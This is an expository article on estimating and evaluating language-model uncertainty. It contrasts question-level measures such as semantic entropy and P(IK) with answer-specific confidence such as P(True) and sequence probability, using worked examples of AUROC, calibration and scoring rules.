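# Question-Level Uncertainty and Answer-Specific Confidence in the Evaluation of Language Models

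## How a language model's uncertainty is estimated and tested

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It answers factual questions fluently whether or not it is right, so the wording seldom signals an error. Uncertainty estimation assigns the model's output a number meant to flag likely errors before anyone checks the answer, so that a user can discard doubtful answers or pass them to a person. One popular family of methods asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers vary. Researchers test such a method by checking whether its number predicts mistakes, but they usually grade only one answer to each question, even though the number describes variation across many possible answers.

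### From tokens to answers

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x*, its sequence probability, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

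$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

In an invented example, a model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" gives the first token "Canberra" a probability of 0.40, "Sydney" 0.28, "It" 0.25 and "Melbourne" 0.07. The model always stops after naming a city. If "'s" follows "It" with probability 0.98, and "Canberra" follows "It's" with probability 0.82, then the answer "It's Canberra" has a sequence probability of 0.25 × 0.98 × 0.82, or about 0.20.

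The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as answers get longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.12, while three give 0.73. Many researchers therefore average the log-probability over the tokens instead of summing it, which is called length normalisation. It has had some success in practice, though Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, concede that it has little theoretical justification.

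The model's answer depends on the decoding method as well as the token probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which here gives "Canberra" each time, but it can miss the most probable complete answer. For example, a first token may have probability 0.6 and a best continuation with probability 0.5, while another first token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 1. Greedy decoding takes the first option and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although the second leads to an answer with probability 0.40. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial answers at each step. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs can give different answers.

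Temperature controls how random the draw is. As Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, set it out, the temperature τ divides every token score *z* before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of "Canberra" as the first token from 0.40 to 0.52 and reduces that of "Melbourne" from 0.07 to 0.02. At 0.1, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.96, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens the probabilities, to 0.33 for "Canberra" and 0.14 for "Melbourne". Users cannot always adjust the setting on current commercial models. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to them, says in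 its documentation that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores it, and OpenAI states in its *Create chat completion* reference that support for such parameters varies, particularly among newer reasoning models.

### Ten answers to one question

The model next answers the Australian question ten times at temperature 1. These extra answers, called reference samples, serve only to estimate uncertainty.

| Answer as written | Times sampled | Meaning |
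|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 2 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 3 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 1 | Melbourne |

The traditional measure of spread is entropy. Computed over strings of text, it goes by the name of predictive entropy:

$$PE(x) = -\sum_s p(s \mid x)\,\ln p(s \mid x)$$

It equals 0 when one string has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more strings. No one can sum over every string a model might produce, so researchers estimate the entropy from samples. With the observed shares 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 standing in for the true probabilities, the ten answers give 1.28. (Ten different strings would give 2.30.)

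Part of that 1.28 comes from the model's wavering between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", which matters to nobody who wants to know the capital. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrated the trouble with the capital of France. Three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94 whether they read "Paris", "Rome" and "London" or "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London". In the second case the model is in fact fairly sure of the meaning. Their remedy was to sort the samples into meaning clusters first, add up the probabilities inside each cluster *c*, and take the entropy over clusters:

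$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

This is semantic entropy. In the French example, it is 0.94 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. In the Australian example, the clusters have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy drops from 1.28 to 0.90.

The procedure sorts answers into clusters by mutual entailment, treating two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other. To test this, Kuhn and colleagues gave a smaller language model, trained to recognise entailment, both answers in both orders, along with the question, because an answer such as "Canberra" implies nothing on its own. The procedure compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches. On 300 hand-labelled samples for each dataset, the entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA,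 a set of trivia questions, and about 95% of the time on CoQA, where the questions concern a supplied passage. In one error that Farquhar and colleagues report, the procedure put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different clusters as the launch date of a television service, and so rated the model as uncertain even though both answers were correct.

Estimators differ in how they calculate entropy from the samples. The one in the 2023 paper averages −ln *p* over the distinct clusters, giving rare meanings the same weight as common ones. For cluster probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives 1.34. The later paper by Farquhar and colleagues rescales the cluster probabilities to sum to 1 and weights each term by its probability, which gives 0.90, the entropy by definition. They also propose a "discrete" version that uses only the share of samples in each cluster, as in the Australian calculation.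 This version doesn't require token probabilities and performed about as well in their experiments.

Ten samples give only rough estimates. A meaning with a true probability of 0.1 is missing from ten independent draws about 35% of the time, so a second batch could easily leave Melbourne out. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the entropy of 100 samples as a proxy for the true value and scores ten-sample estimates by their squared distance from it. More samples seem to do little to improve error prediction, though. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 per question on CoQA and saw no significant improvement beyond 10.

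### The usual test

The standard experiment for testing whether high entropy goes with wrong answers uses a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers. For each question, the model produces one answer for grading, called the scored answer, often by greedy decoding or something close to it. The experimenter labels this answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer in the dataset, then draws the reference samples and computes the uncertainty score from them. Finally, the experimenter measures how well the score separates correct scored answers from incorrect ones across all the questions.

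Labelling answers as correct or incorrect is harder than it sounds. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, exceeded 0.3. A manual check of 200 answers per dataset agreed with this rule 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to grade answers and found it about 95% accurate. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tabulated fourteen earlier studies, only two of which relied on human graders.

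Besides adding noise, such errors can change how uncertainty methods rank. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the common labelling rules disagree substantially with one another, and that the ranking changes with the rule. With their reference labels, which average over several grading models, semantic entropy without length normalisation was among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases. With the rule most favourable to it, the figure was 33.3%. Small published differences between methods are therefore somewhat suspect, at least when the labels come from a single automatic rule.

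For the last step most studies report the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. For an entropy, higher confidence simply means a lower value. Five questions are enough to show the calculation:

| Question | Semantic entropy | Scored answer |
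|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | correct |
| B | 0.33 | correct |
| C | 0.69 | incorrect |
| D (capital of Australia) | 0.90 | correct |
| E | 1.61 | incorrect |

Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the two incorrect ones gives six pairs. The correct answer has the lower entropy in every pair except D and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If C's entropy had also been 0.90, that pair would have counted as half, and the AUROC would have been 5.5/6, or 0.92. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a score that orders every pair correctly has an AUROC of 1.

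On real data, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.691 for entropy over strings, so grouping answers by meaning helps. Methods of this kind cannot detect some of the remaining errors, because a model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times, with an entropy of 0. Wrong labels also lower the measured AUROC. According to a formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues derive, flipping each label at random with probability 0.1 lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74. The formula is exact when there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

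An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the cases kept against the share of cases rejected. It shows more directly how many errors a filter would remove, which a user cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.83. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2010) introduced the curve to compare programs that classify patients from gene activity and may decline doubtful cases. The area under the curve, the AUARC, is the average accuracy of the answers kept as the experimenter rejects more and more of the least confident ones.

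In the five-question example, accuracy is 3/5 with nothing rejected. Rejecting E raises it to 3/4. Rejecting D as well, which was correct, lowers it to 2/3, and then rejecting C leaves only correct answers. The AUARC is the average of 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1, which is 0.80. An ideal score would reject both incorrect answers first and get 0.87, while random rejection would get 0.60 on average, the same as the model's accuracy with nothing rejected. Lin and colleagues report these two values beside their results, and the AUARC is hard to interpret without them because it also depends on the model's accuracy. For example, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports similar AUROCs for semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.787) and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages (0.750), but AUARCs of 0.731 and 0.360. Since the AUROCs are so similar, most of the gap in AUARC must come from how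 often the model answered correctly on each dataset.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so dividing every confidence value by ten would change neither. Calibration is a separate property, which is how closely stated probabilities match the observed frequency of correct answers. Of the answers given a confidence of 0.7, about 70% should be right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If seven of ten answers at 0.9 are correct and six of ten at 0.6 are correct, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is 0.1.

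Neither property guarantees the other. If a model is right 60% of the time, a score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. An entropy of 0.90 is not a probability, so its calibration can't be tested until it is converted into one. The share of samples in a cluster, such as the 0.6 for Canberra, can be used as a probability directly. Lamb and colleagues tested seven ways of assigning confidence to clusters and found the unadjusted models poorly calibrated on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Fitting a single temperature on separate questions improved both calibration and AUROC overall.

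The test doesn't require the scored answer to be one of the reference samples. Kuhn and colleagues obtained the scored answer by beam search and the samples by ordinary sampling, while Farquhar and colleagues generated one extra answer at low temperature for grading. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) grades the model's most likely answer. Lamb and colleagues also tried taking the scored answer from the cluster with the highest confidence, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compares results for greedy and majority-vote answers. For the Australian question, the scored answer might be "Sydney" or "The capital is Canberra", even though the latter string isn't among the ten samples used to compute the 0.90.

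## Uncertainty about a question and confidence in an answer

That 0.90 stays the same whether the scored answer is "Canberra", "Sydney" or a sentence the model never sampled, because the entropy formula doesn't include the scored answer. Lin and colleagues base their terminology on this fact, writing uncertainty as U(*x*), a function of the input alone, and confidence as C(*x*, *s*), a function of the input and a particular answer *s*. Both also depend on the model, which the notation omits. In their simplest versions, U(*x*) is the entropy over strings, PE(*x*), and C(*x*, *s*) is the sequence probability, *p*(*s* | *x*).

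A score measures answer-specific confidence if its value can change when the answer changes and the question stays the same. A score calculated from several answers can still measure question-level uncertainty. Semantic entropy, for example, uses ten sampled answers but gives one value for the question. Drawing new reference samples may change that value, but the new value still applies to every answer. The sequence probability is an answer-specific confidence because it can differ between two answers to the same question, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney".

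Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a number as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The variance is an uncertainty measure because it describes how wide the whole prediction is. For a particular value *y*, the negative z-score −|*y* − μ|/σ can serve as a confidence measure, since it is minus the distance from *y* to the mean in standard deviations.

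Suppose a forecast of tomorrow's temperature has a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Its uncertainty, measured by variance, is 4 regardless of the actual temperature. Confidence in a particular temperature can be measured as the negative of its distance from the mean in standard deviations, which gives −0.5 for 21 °C and −3 for 26 °C. A second forecast with the same mean and a standard deviation of 6 °C has a higher variance, 36, but also a higher confidence in 26 °C, −1. More uncertainty about the prediction can therefore go with more confidence in a particular value, so the two aren't simply opposites.

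The z-score gives 20 °C a confidence of 0 under both forecasts, even though the temperature is much more likely to land near 20 °C if the narrow forecast is right. The height of the bell curve at 20 °C does differ, at 0.20 for the narrow forecast and 0.07 for the wider one. An answer-specific score can therefore rank the candidate answers to one question sensibly and still be useless for comparing questions.

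Averaging an answer-specific confidence over the model's answers gives a question-level score. Entropy is one such average, the mean of −ln *p*(*s* | *x*) with each answer weighted by its probability. But the confidence in a particular answer can't be recovered from the average. For example, an entropy of 0.90 isn't enough to work out how confident the model is in "Sydney".

*Luq* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of answers at least 100 words long, uses the same terms and specifies what each score should rank. Across questions, lower uncertainty should go with responses that are more factual as a group. Among responses to one question, higher confidence should go with the more factual response. The main experiment does not quite test either condition, because it correlates each question's uncertainty with the factuality of only the first response. An unusually good or bad first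 response therefore counts against the uncertainty score.

### Three invented cases

In the following three examples, the confidence in an answer is the share of reference samples with the same meaning. The answers to the Australian question again have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When asked to name a moon of Jupiter, the model gives Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto equally often. When asked for the capital of Turkey, it gives Istanbul every time, although the correct answer is Ankara.

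| Question | Answer | Correct? | Semantic entropy, U(*x*) | Share of samples, C(*x*, *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | yes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Capital of Australia | Melbourne | no | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A moon of Jupiter | Europa | yes | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| Capital of Turkey | Istanbul | no | 0 | 1.00 |

For the Australian question, both scores do what they should. The entropy is moderate because the model's answers disagree moderately, and the common answer gets higher confidence than the rare one. But only the confidence can separate the two answers. A filter that accepts answers with an entropy below 1 keeps both "Canberra" and "Melbourne", and lowering the limit to 0.8 rejects both. A filter that requires a share of at least 0.5 keeps "Canberra" and rejects "Melbourne".

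The Jupiter question has the highest entropy in the table, 1.39, although the model never gets it wrong. That value accurately describes how widely the answers vary, but a score meant to predict errors should be close to its minimum here. The share of samples is also misleading, because each correct moon gets 0.25, which is less than the 0.30 for "Sydney". The shares of different answers must add up to 1, so four correct answers can't all have a high share. Probabilities of being correct don't have to add up to 1, so all four moons could have 0.99.

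*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a request to name a desert animal. All valid replies are equally good, and the model's probability spreads across them. Sometimes a question unintentionally allows two answers. Lin and colleagues point out that, as of 2023, the Philadelphia Eagles' latest Super Bowl win could be dated to either 2017 or 2018, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. They class such variation as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and better training could reduce it. Entropy measures the total of the two, so a high value may mean that the model doesn't know the answer or only that the question has many correct answers.

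On the Turkish question, both scores are as good as they can be, but the answer is wrong. The entropy again describes the answers accurately, since they don't vary at all. The confidence in "Istanbul" is 1, but it should be near 0 if it is to predict correctness. Drawing a thousand samples instead of ten would change nothing. Lin and colleagues concede that their methods may miss factual errors that a model picked up from its training text. They also note that the methods fail when the sampling temperature is 0, which makes the samples for every question identical, as they are for the Turkish one. Questions too vague to answer can have a similar effect if the model settles on one reading. Goloburda and colleagues found that such questions and those with several valid answers cause opposite kinds of failure.

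Over the four answers in the table, the AUROC is 0.125 for the entropy and 0.5 for the share of samples. The difference comes from the two pairs that compare a correct answer with "Melbourne". Both scores rank "Istanbul" as more likely to be correct than either correct answer. These results shouldn't be generalized, because there are only four answers and they were chosen to be difficult for the scores. Both scores measure how the model distributes its answers, so they predict correctness only to the extent that this distribution is correlated with correctness.

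### P(IK) and P(True)

A more direct approach is to estimate correctness itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this at both levels in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, a year before Lin and colleagues set out their terms. P(True), the probability a model gives that a specific answer is correct, is an answer-specific confidence. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability the model gives that it will answer a question correctly when sampling at temperature 1. This is a question-level score, like entropy, although it rises when the model is more likely to be right and entropy falls.

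To obtain P(True), the researchers sampled an answer, then put it and the question into a new prompt that asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) was the probability the model gave to option A. This needed no training. The label was whether that specific answer was correct, and the tasks included trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and writing Python functions. P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 0.5 without examples in the prompt, but much better calibrated with twenty examples. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

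In a variation, the prompt also listed five sampled answers, and the model judged one of them. When the question was who was the third president of the United States, the list contained Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model had to judge whether Monroe was correct. Adding the list improved results on short answers but helped less with long ones, such as computer programs. The list gives the model information about how much its answers vary, but P(True) is still answer-specific because the model judges only one answer.

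P(IK) did require training. The researchers added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole of it on trivia questions. For each question they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and graded them all. If 20 were correct, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The standard training loss for a prediction *q* on these 30 copies is

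$$-20\ln q - 10\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest when 20/*q* = 10/(1 − *q*), or *q* = 2/3. The model thus learns to predict the share of its sampled answers that are correct, which is the expected accuracy. At no point does the extra output see a proposed answer.

To compute the AUROC, the researchers needed a yes-or-no label, so they counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were correct. With these labels, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia questions. The cut-off discards a lot of information, since a question the model answers correctly 55% of the time gets the same label as one it always answers correctly.

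The input *x* includes the whole prompt, so P(IK) can change when the prompt does. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

P(IK) should also depend on the model, since different models know different things. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. On questions that only A answered correctly, P(IK) averaged 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it averaged 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. The gaps are in the expected direction but small, so much of P(IK) may reflect how hard a question is for models in general.

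If both quantities were exactly right, P(IK) would be the average of P(True) over the model's answers:

$$P(\mathrm{IK} \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\,P(\mathrm{True} \mid x, s)$$

Perfect values of P(True) would be 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney and Melbourne, which gives a P(IK) of 0.6 for the Australian question. P(IK) would be 1 for the Jupiter question, because every moon the model names is correct, and 0 for the Turkish question. Predicting correctness instead of measuring spread therefore resolves all three cases in principle. However, even a perfectly accurate P(IK) can't distinguish "Canberra" from "Melbourne".

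Both measures are imperfect in practice. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, so they evaluate these less accurately than answers from elsewhere. A model that has wrongly learned that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey may well confirm that answer, so the Turkish case remains the hardest of the three. The Jupiter case also appeared in their results. They also measured the entropy of 200 sampled answers, which became less useful on programming problems as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked.

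Even a perfect P(IK) measures how likely a model is to answer correctly, not whether it knows the answer in the everyday sense. Kadavath and colleagues give an example, which they credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans, of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75 even if it doesn't know what "composite" means.

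### Disagreement over the terms

Researchers have not settled on one vocabulary. *Confidence over Time* (2026) notes that the literature often uses "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) write in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* that no definition of uncertainty estimation for language models is universally accepted. The choice of definition matters because it determines what a score may depend on, which limits the tests that make sense.

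Ielanskyi and colleagues define an uncertainty measure as a function of the input and the model's parameters, but not of any answer. They want it to help assess how risky it is to make a prediction for this input with this model. An experimenter can test such a measure without grading any answers. For example, it should be no lower for inputs from a source unlike the training data, or for inputs that someone has deliberately garbled. An answer-specific score can't be tested this way until the experimenter picks an answer to score.

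For question answering, however, Ielanskyi and colleagues correlate this measure with the correctness of one generated answer, as most of the field does. If the experimenter samples "Canberra" once and "Melbourne" the next time, the correctness label changes while the uncertainty stays the same. The definition does allow scores based on the greedy answer, because the input and the model together determine that answer.

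Bakman and colleagues instead define the score on the query and the response together. They judge a score by how often it gives a correct response lower uncertainty than an incorrect one, where the two responses belong to questions drawn separately from a dataset. Apart from ties and a constant factor, this is the AUROC. The definition is broad enough to compare 19 methods, including semantic entropy, which ignores the response, and others that give each response its own value. This comparison is useful to someone who wants to know which score filters out the most errors.

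Comparing a randomly drawn correct answer with a randomly drawn incorrect one is a poor way to test whether a score can tell a model's good answer from its bad answer to the same question. With 1,000 questions, as in each of the test sets, two separate draws come from the same question only once in a thousand times. If the experimenter grades only one answer per question, the test never compares a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. A method could then treat all answers to a question alike without doing any worse on the test.

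In *Semantic Density*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) avoid the contested words and call a score either prompt-wise or response-wise. They object to semantic entropy because it is prompt-wise. A model can give very different responses to one prompt, they argue, so a single score for all of them is problematic. Their own measure, semantic density, is response-wise. In keeping with their objection, they generated ten responses to each question and scored and graded every distinct one. The AUROC therefore compares correct and incorrect responses to the same question, and a prompt-wise score gets only half credit for each such pair because it is the same for both responses. Lin and colleagues also graded many answers per question, but they tested uncertainty against expected accuracy and confidence against the correctness of each answer.

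In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this distinction but do not apply it. When a model is asked for the capital of France, they explain, uncertainty concerns the distribution over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and every other plausible answer, while confidence is the probability of one answer, such as Paris. They treat the two words as antonyms because they want a score before the model has generated anything, when nobody can list the possible answers. Such a score makes it possible to test whether a system can decide in advance to look up documents or hand the question to a larger model.

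Treating uncertainty and confidence as opposites does no harm when each question has only one scored answer. Each question then has one score and one label, so uncertainty with its sign reversed can serve as confidence. The difference matters when a second answer to the same question is graded, because both answers share the question's uncertainty but can have different confidence scores.

Chen and colleagues' use of "query-level" can also mislead readers of the other papers. They classify methods by when the score is calculated and reserve "query-level" for scores that need no generated answer. Semantic entropy requires sampling answers, so they list it as an answer-level method. Qiu and Miikkulainen instead classify methods by whether the score differs between answers to the same prompt. Semantic entropy doesn't, so they treat it as the standard example of a prompt-wise score.

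Even two studies of whether a model knows the answer to a question may use different labels. Chen and colleagues count a question as answerable if the greedy answer is correct. They chose this standard because it is quick and reproducible, but concede that it may not show the model at its best. Kadavath and colleagues use the share of correct answers sampled at temperature 1, with a cut-off at one half. Suppose the correct answer is a single token with probability 0.4, and four wrong ones have 0.15 each. Greedy decoding picks the correct answer, so the question is answerable by the first standard, but by the second the model doesn't know the answer, because only 40% of sampled answers are correct.

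## Which score best predicts which kind of answer

A model that answers a question correctly under greedy decoding may still be wrong most of the time when it samples. The chance that a scored answer is correct therefore depends on how the experimenter obtains it, and so does the score that best predicts correctness.

We can calculate this chance if we assume that exactly one meaning is correct for each question and that the model's probabilities over meanings are calibrated in a strict sense. For example, among all the questions on which the model divides its probability into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as it did for the capital of Australia, the most probable meaning must be correct for 60%, the next for 30% and the last for 10%.

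### The chance of being correct

Let *p*(*c*) be the probability of meaning *c*, and let *p*(*s*) now be the probability of the meaning that answer *s* expresses. If the experimenter knows which answer to score, its chance of being correct under calibration is *p*(*s*). If the experimenter always grades the most probable meaning, that chance is max *p*, the largest probability of any meaning.

Suppose instead that the model will sample one answer at temperature 1, and the experimenter needs a prediction before seeing it. The model draws meaning *c* with probability *p*(*c*), and that meaning is correct with probability *p*(*c*). Adding up over all meanings gives

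$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_c p(c)\cdot p(c) = \sum_c p(c)^2$$

| Scored answer | Chance of being correct | Australian question |
|---|---|---|
| A known answer *s* | *p*(*s*) | 0.60 for Canberra, 0.30 for Sydney, 0.10 for Melbourne |
| The most probable meaning | max *p* | 0.60 |
| An unseen sample at temperature 1 | Σ*p*² | 0.46 |

Based on the spread alone, the share of correct samples could be 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1, with those same numbers as their probabilities, so the average is 0.46. The actual share is 0.6, but only someone who already knows that the capital is Canberra can tell.

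The sum of squares is also the collision probability, the probability that two independent samples agree. If the model is calibrated, the correct answer behaves like one more draw from the model's distribution, so a sampled answer is as likely to match the correct answer as to match another sample. *Near-optimal algorithms for private estimation and sequential testing of collision probability* (2025) notes that ecologists use the same quantity, called the Simpson index, to measure species diversity.

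This suggests estimating it by the share of sample pairs that agree, a method that *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) traces to Simpson. The ten Australian answers form 45 pairs. Six answers meaning Canberra make 15 agreeing pairs and three meaning Sydney make 3, so the estimate is 18/45, or 0.40. Summing the squares of the observed shares gives 0.46. This method overestimates on average because it counts each sample as agreeing with itself. The largest observed share also overestimates the largest probability on average. If two answers each have probability 0.5, the larger share among ten samples averages 0.62.

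### What entropy predicts

Entropy is the right predictor when the experimenter uses the logarithmic loss to grade the model's whole distribution rather than one answer. This loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct meaning. For the Australian distribution, it is 0.51 if Canberra is correct, 1.20 if Sydney is and 2.30 if Melbourne is. Weighting these losses by the model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives an expected loss of 0.90, which is the entropy.

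Logarithmic loss depends on how improbable the correct meaning was. If the model gave it a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.91, three times the loss at 0.1. A test that grades one answer counts one error in either case. Four invented distributions show that this difference can make entropy rank questions in the wrong order.

| Question | Probabilities over meanings | Entropy | max *p* | Σ*p*² |
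|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 and four answers at 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.7 and thirty answers at 0.01 | 1.63 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The most probable answer is correct 60% of the time on question B and 50% on A, so B is the safer question if the experimenter grades that answer. A sampled answer is correct only 40% of the time on B and 50% on A, so A is safer if the experimenter grades a sample. Entropy is lower for A in either case, so ranking the questions by entropy gives the correct order only for sampled answers.

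The AUROC therefore depends on which kind of answer the experimenter grades. Suppose a large test set is half questions like A and half questions like B. If the experimenter grades top answers, ranking by max *p* would give an AUROC of 0.55, and ranking by entropy would give 0.45, which is worse than chance. If the experimenter grades sampled answers, the two figures would swap.

An experimenter who looks at each sampled answer before scoring it can do better than either. Scoring by *p*(*s*) raises the AUROC for sampled answers to 0.67, because it ranks the answer with probability 0.6 on a B question above those with probability 0.1.

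Entropy can fail for sampled answers too. It is higher for C than for D, yet a sampled answer is correct 49% of the time on C and 38% on D. The top answer is also more likely to be correct on C, so entropy ranks C and D in the wrong order for both sampled and top answers. This happens because the thirty rare answers together add 1.38 to the entropy of C. They add only 0.003 to its sum of squares, because a sample rarely matches the true answer when that answer is one of the thirty.

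All three quantities belong to one family, the Rényi entropies, which *Richness Is Not Evenness* defines for orders α other than 1 as

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\log \sum_c p(c)^\alpha$$

As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. At 2 it is −log Σ*p*², and as α approaches infinity it becomes −log max *p*, the min-entropy. Higher orders give more weight to the more probable answers, and the entropy never increases with the order. Low ordinary entropy *H* is therefore still informative, because a sampled answer must be correct with probability at least *e*^(−*H*), and the top answer is at least as likely to be correct. If the assumptions hold, an entropy of 0.1 guarantees a probability of at least 0.90 for both. High entropy guarantees much less. For question C, the lower bound is only 0.20, although the top answer is correct 70% of the time.

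### From scoring rules to G-NLL

These matches follow from a general result about scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe. Under each proper rule, the penalty that forecasters expect when they report those probabilities is a measure of their uncertainty.

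Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, derived measures of uncertainty from scoring rules for ordinary classifiers. Logarithmic loss gives entropy. The Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, gives 1 − Σ*p*². The zero-one score, which is 1 if the most probable class is wrong and 0 if it is right, gives 1 − max *p*.

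Hofman and colleagues also proved that a system allowed to decline to answer minimizes its average loss at every rejection rate by rejecting the cases with the highest expected loss first. If the loss is an error by the top class, this means ranking cases by max *p* and rejecting the lowest first. They checked the result with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each measure worked best for its own loss, and the gap was especially noticeable for the zero-one loss.

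The same ranking is also best for the AUROC. Suppose one question has a chance *a* of a correct answer and another has a smaller chance *b*. The probability that only the first answer is correct is *a*(1 − *b*), and the probability that only the second is correct is *b*(1 − *a*). The first probability is larger by *a* − *b*, so ranking the first question higher puts more pairs in the right order on average.

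Hofman and colleagues point out that all three measures rank cases in the same order when there are only two possible answers, so a benchmark of yes-or-no questions can't show which measure is better.

For language models, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, a paper they revised in 2026, applied this approach to whole output sequences. They start from the expected penalty when the outputs come from the model itself:

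$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[S\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\, y'\big)\right]$$

With the logarithmic score, *S* is −ln *p*(*y*′ | *x*), and the expectation is the entropy over strings. The same score applied to meaning clusters gives semantic entropy. With the zero-one score, *S* is 0 if *y*′ is the model's most probable output *y*\* and 1 otherwise, so the expectation is

$$1 - p(y^* \mid x)$$

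Their full derivation also includes a term for epistemic uncertainty, which compares the model with others that could have fitted the same training data. They leave this term out, as most earlier work does, because it is very hard to estimate for a large model.

The formula 1 − *p*(*y*\* | *x*) does not include the correct answer. It gives the chance that a fresh sample differs from the model's most probable output. This equals the chance that the output is wrong only if the correct answer is distributed like a fresh sample, which is the calibration assumption again. The derivation explains why the measure coherently summarizes the model's distribution, but whether it predicts errors has to be tested empirically.

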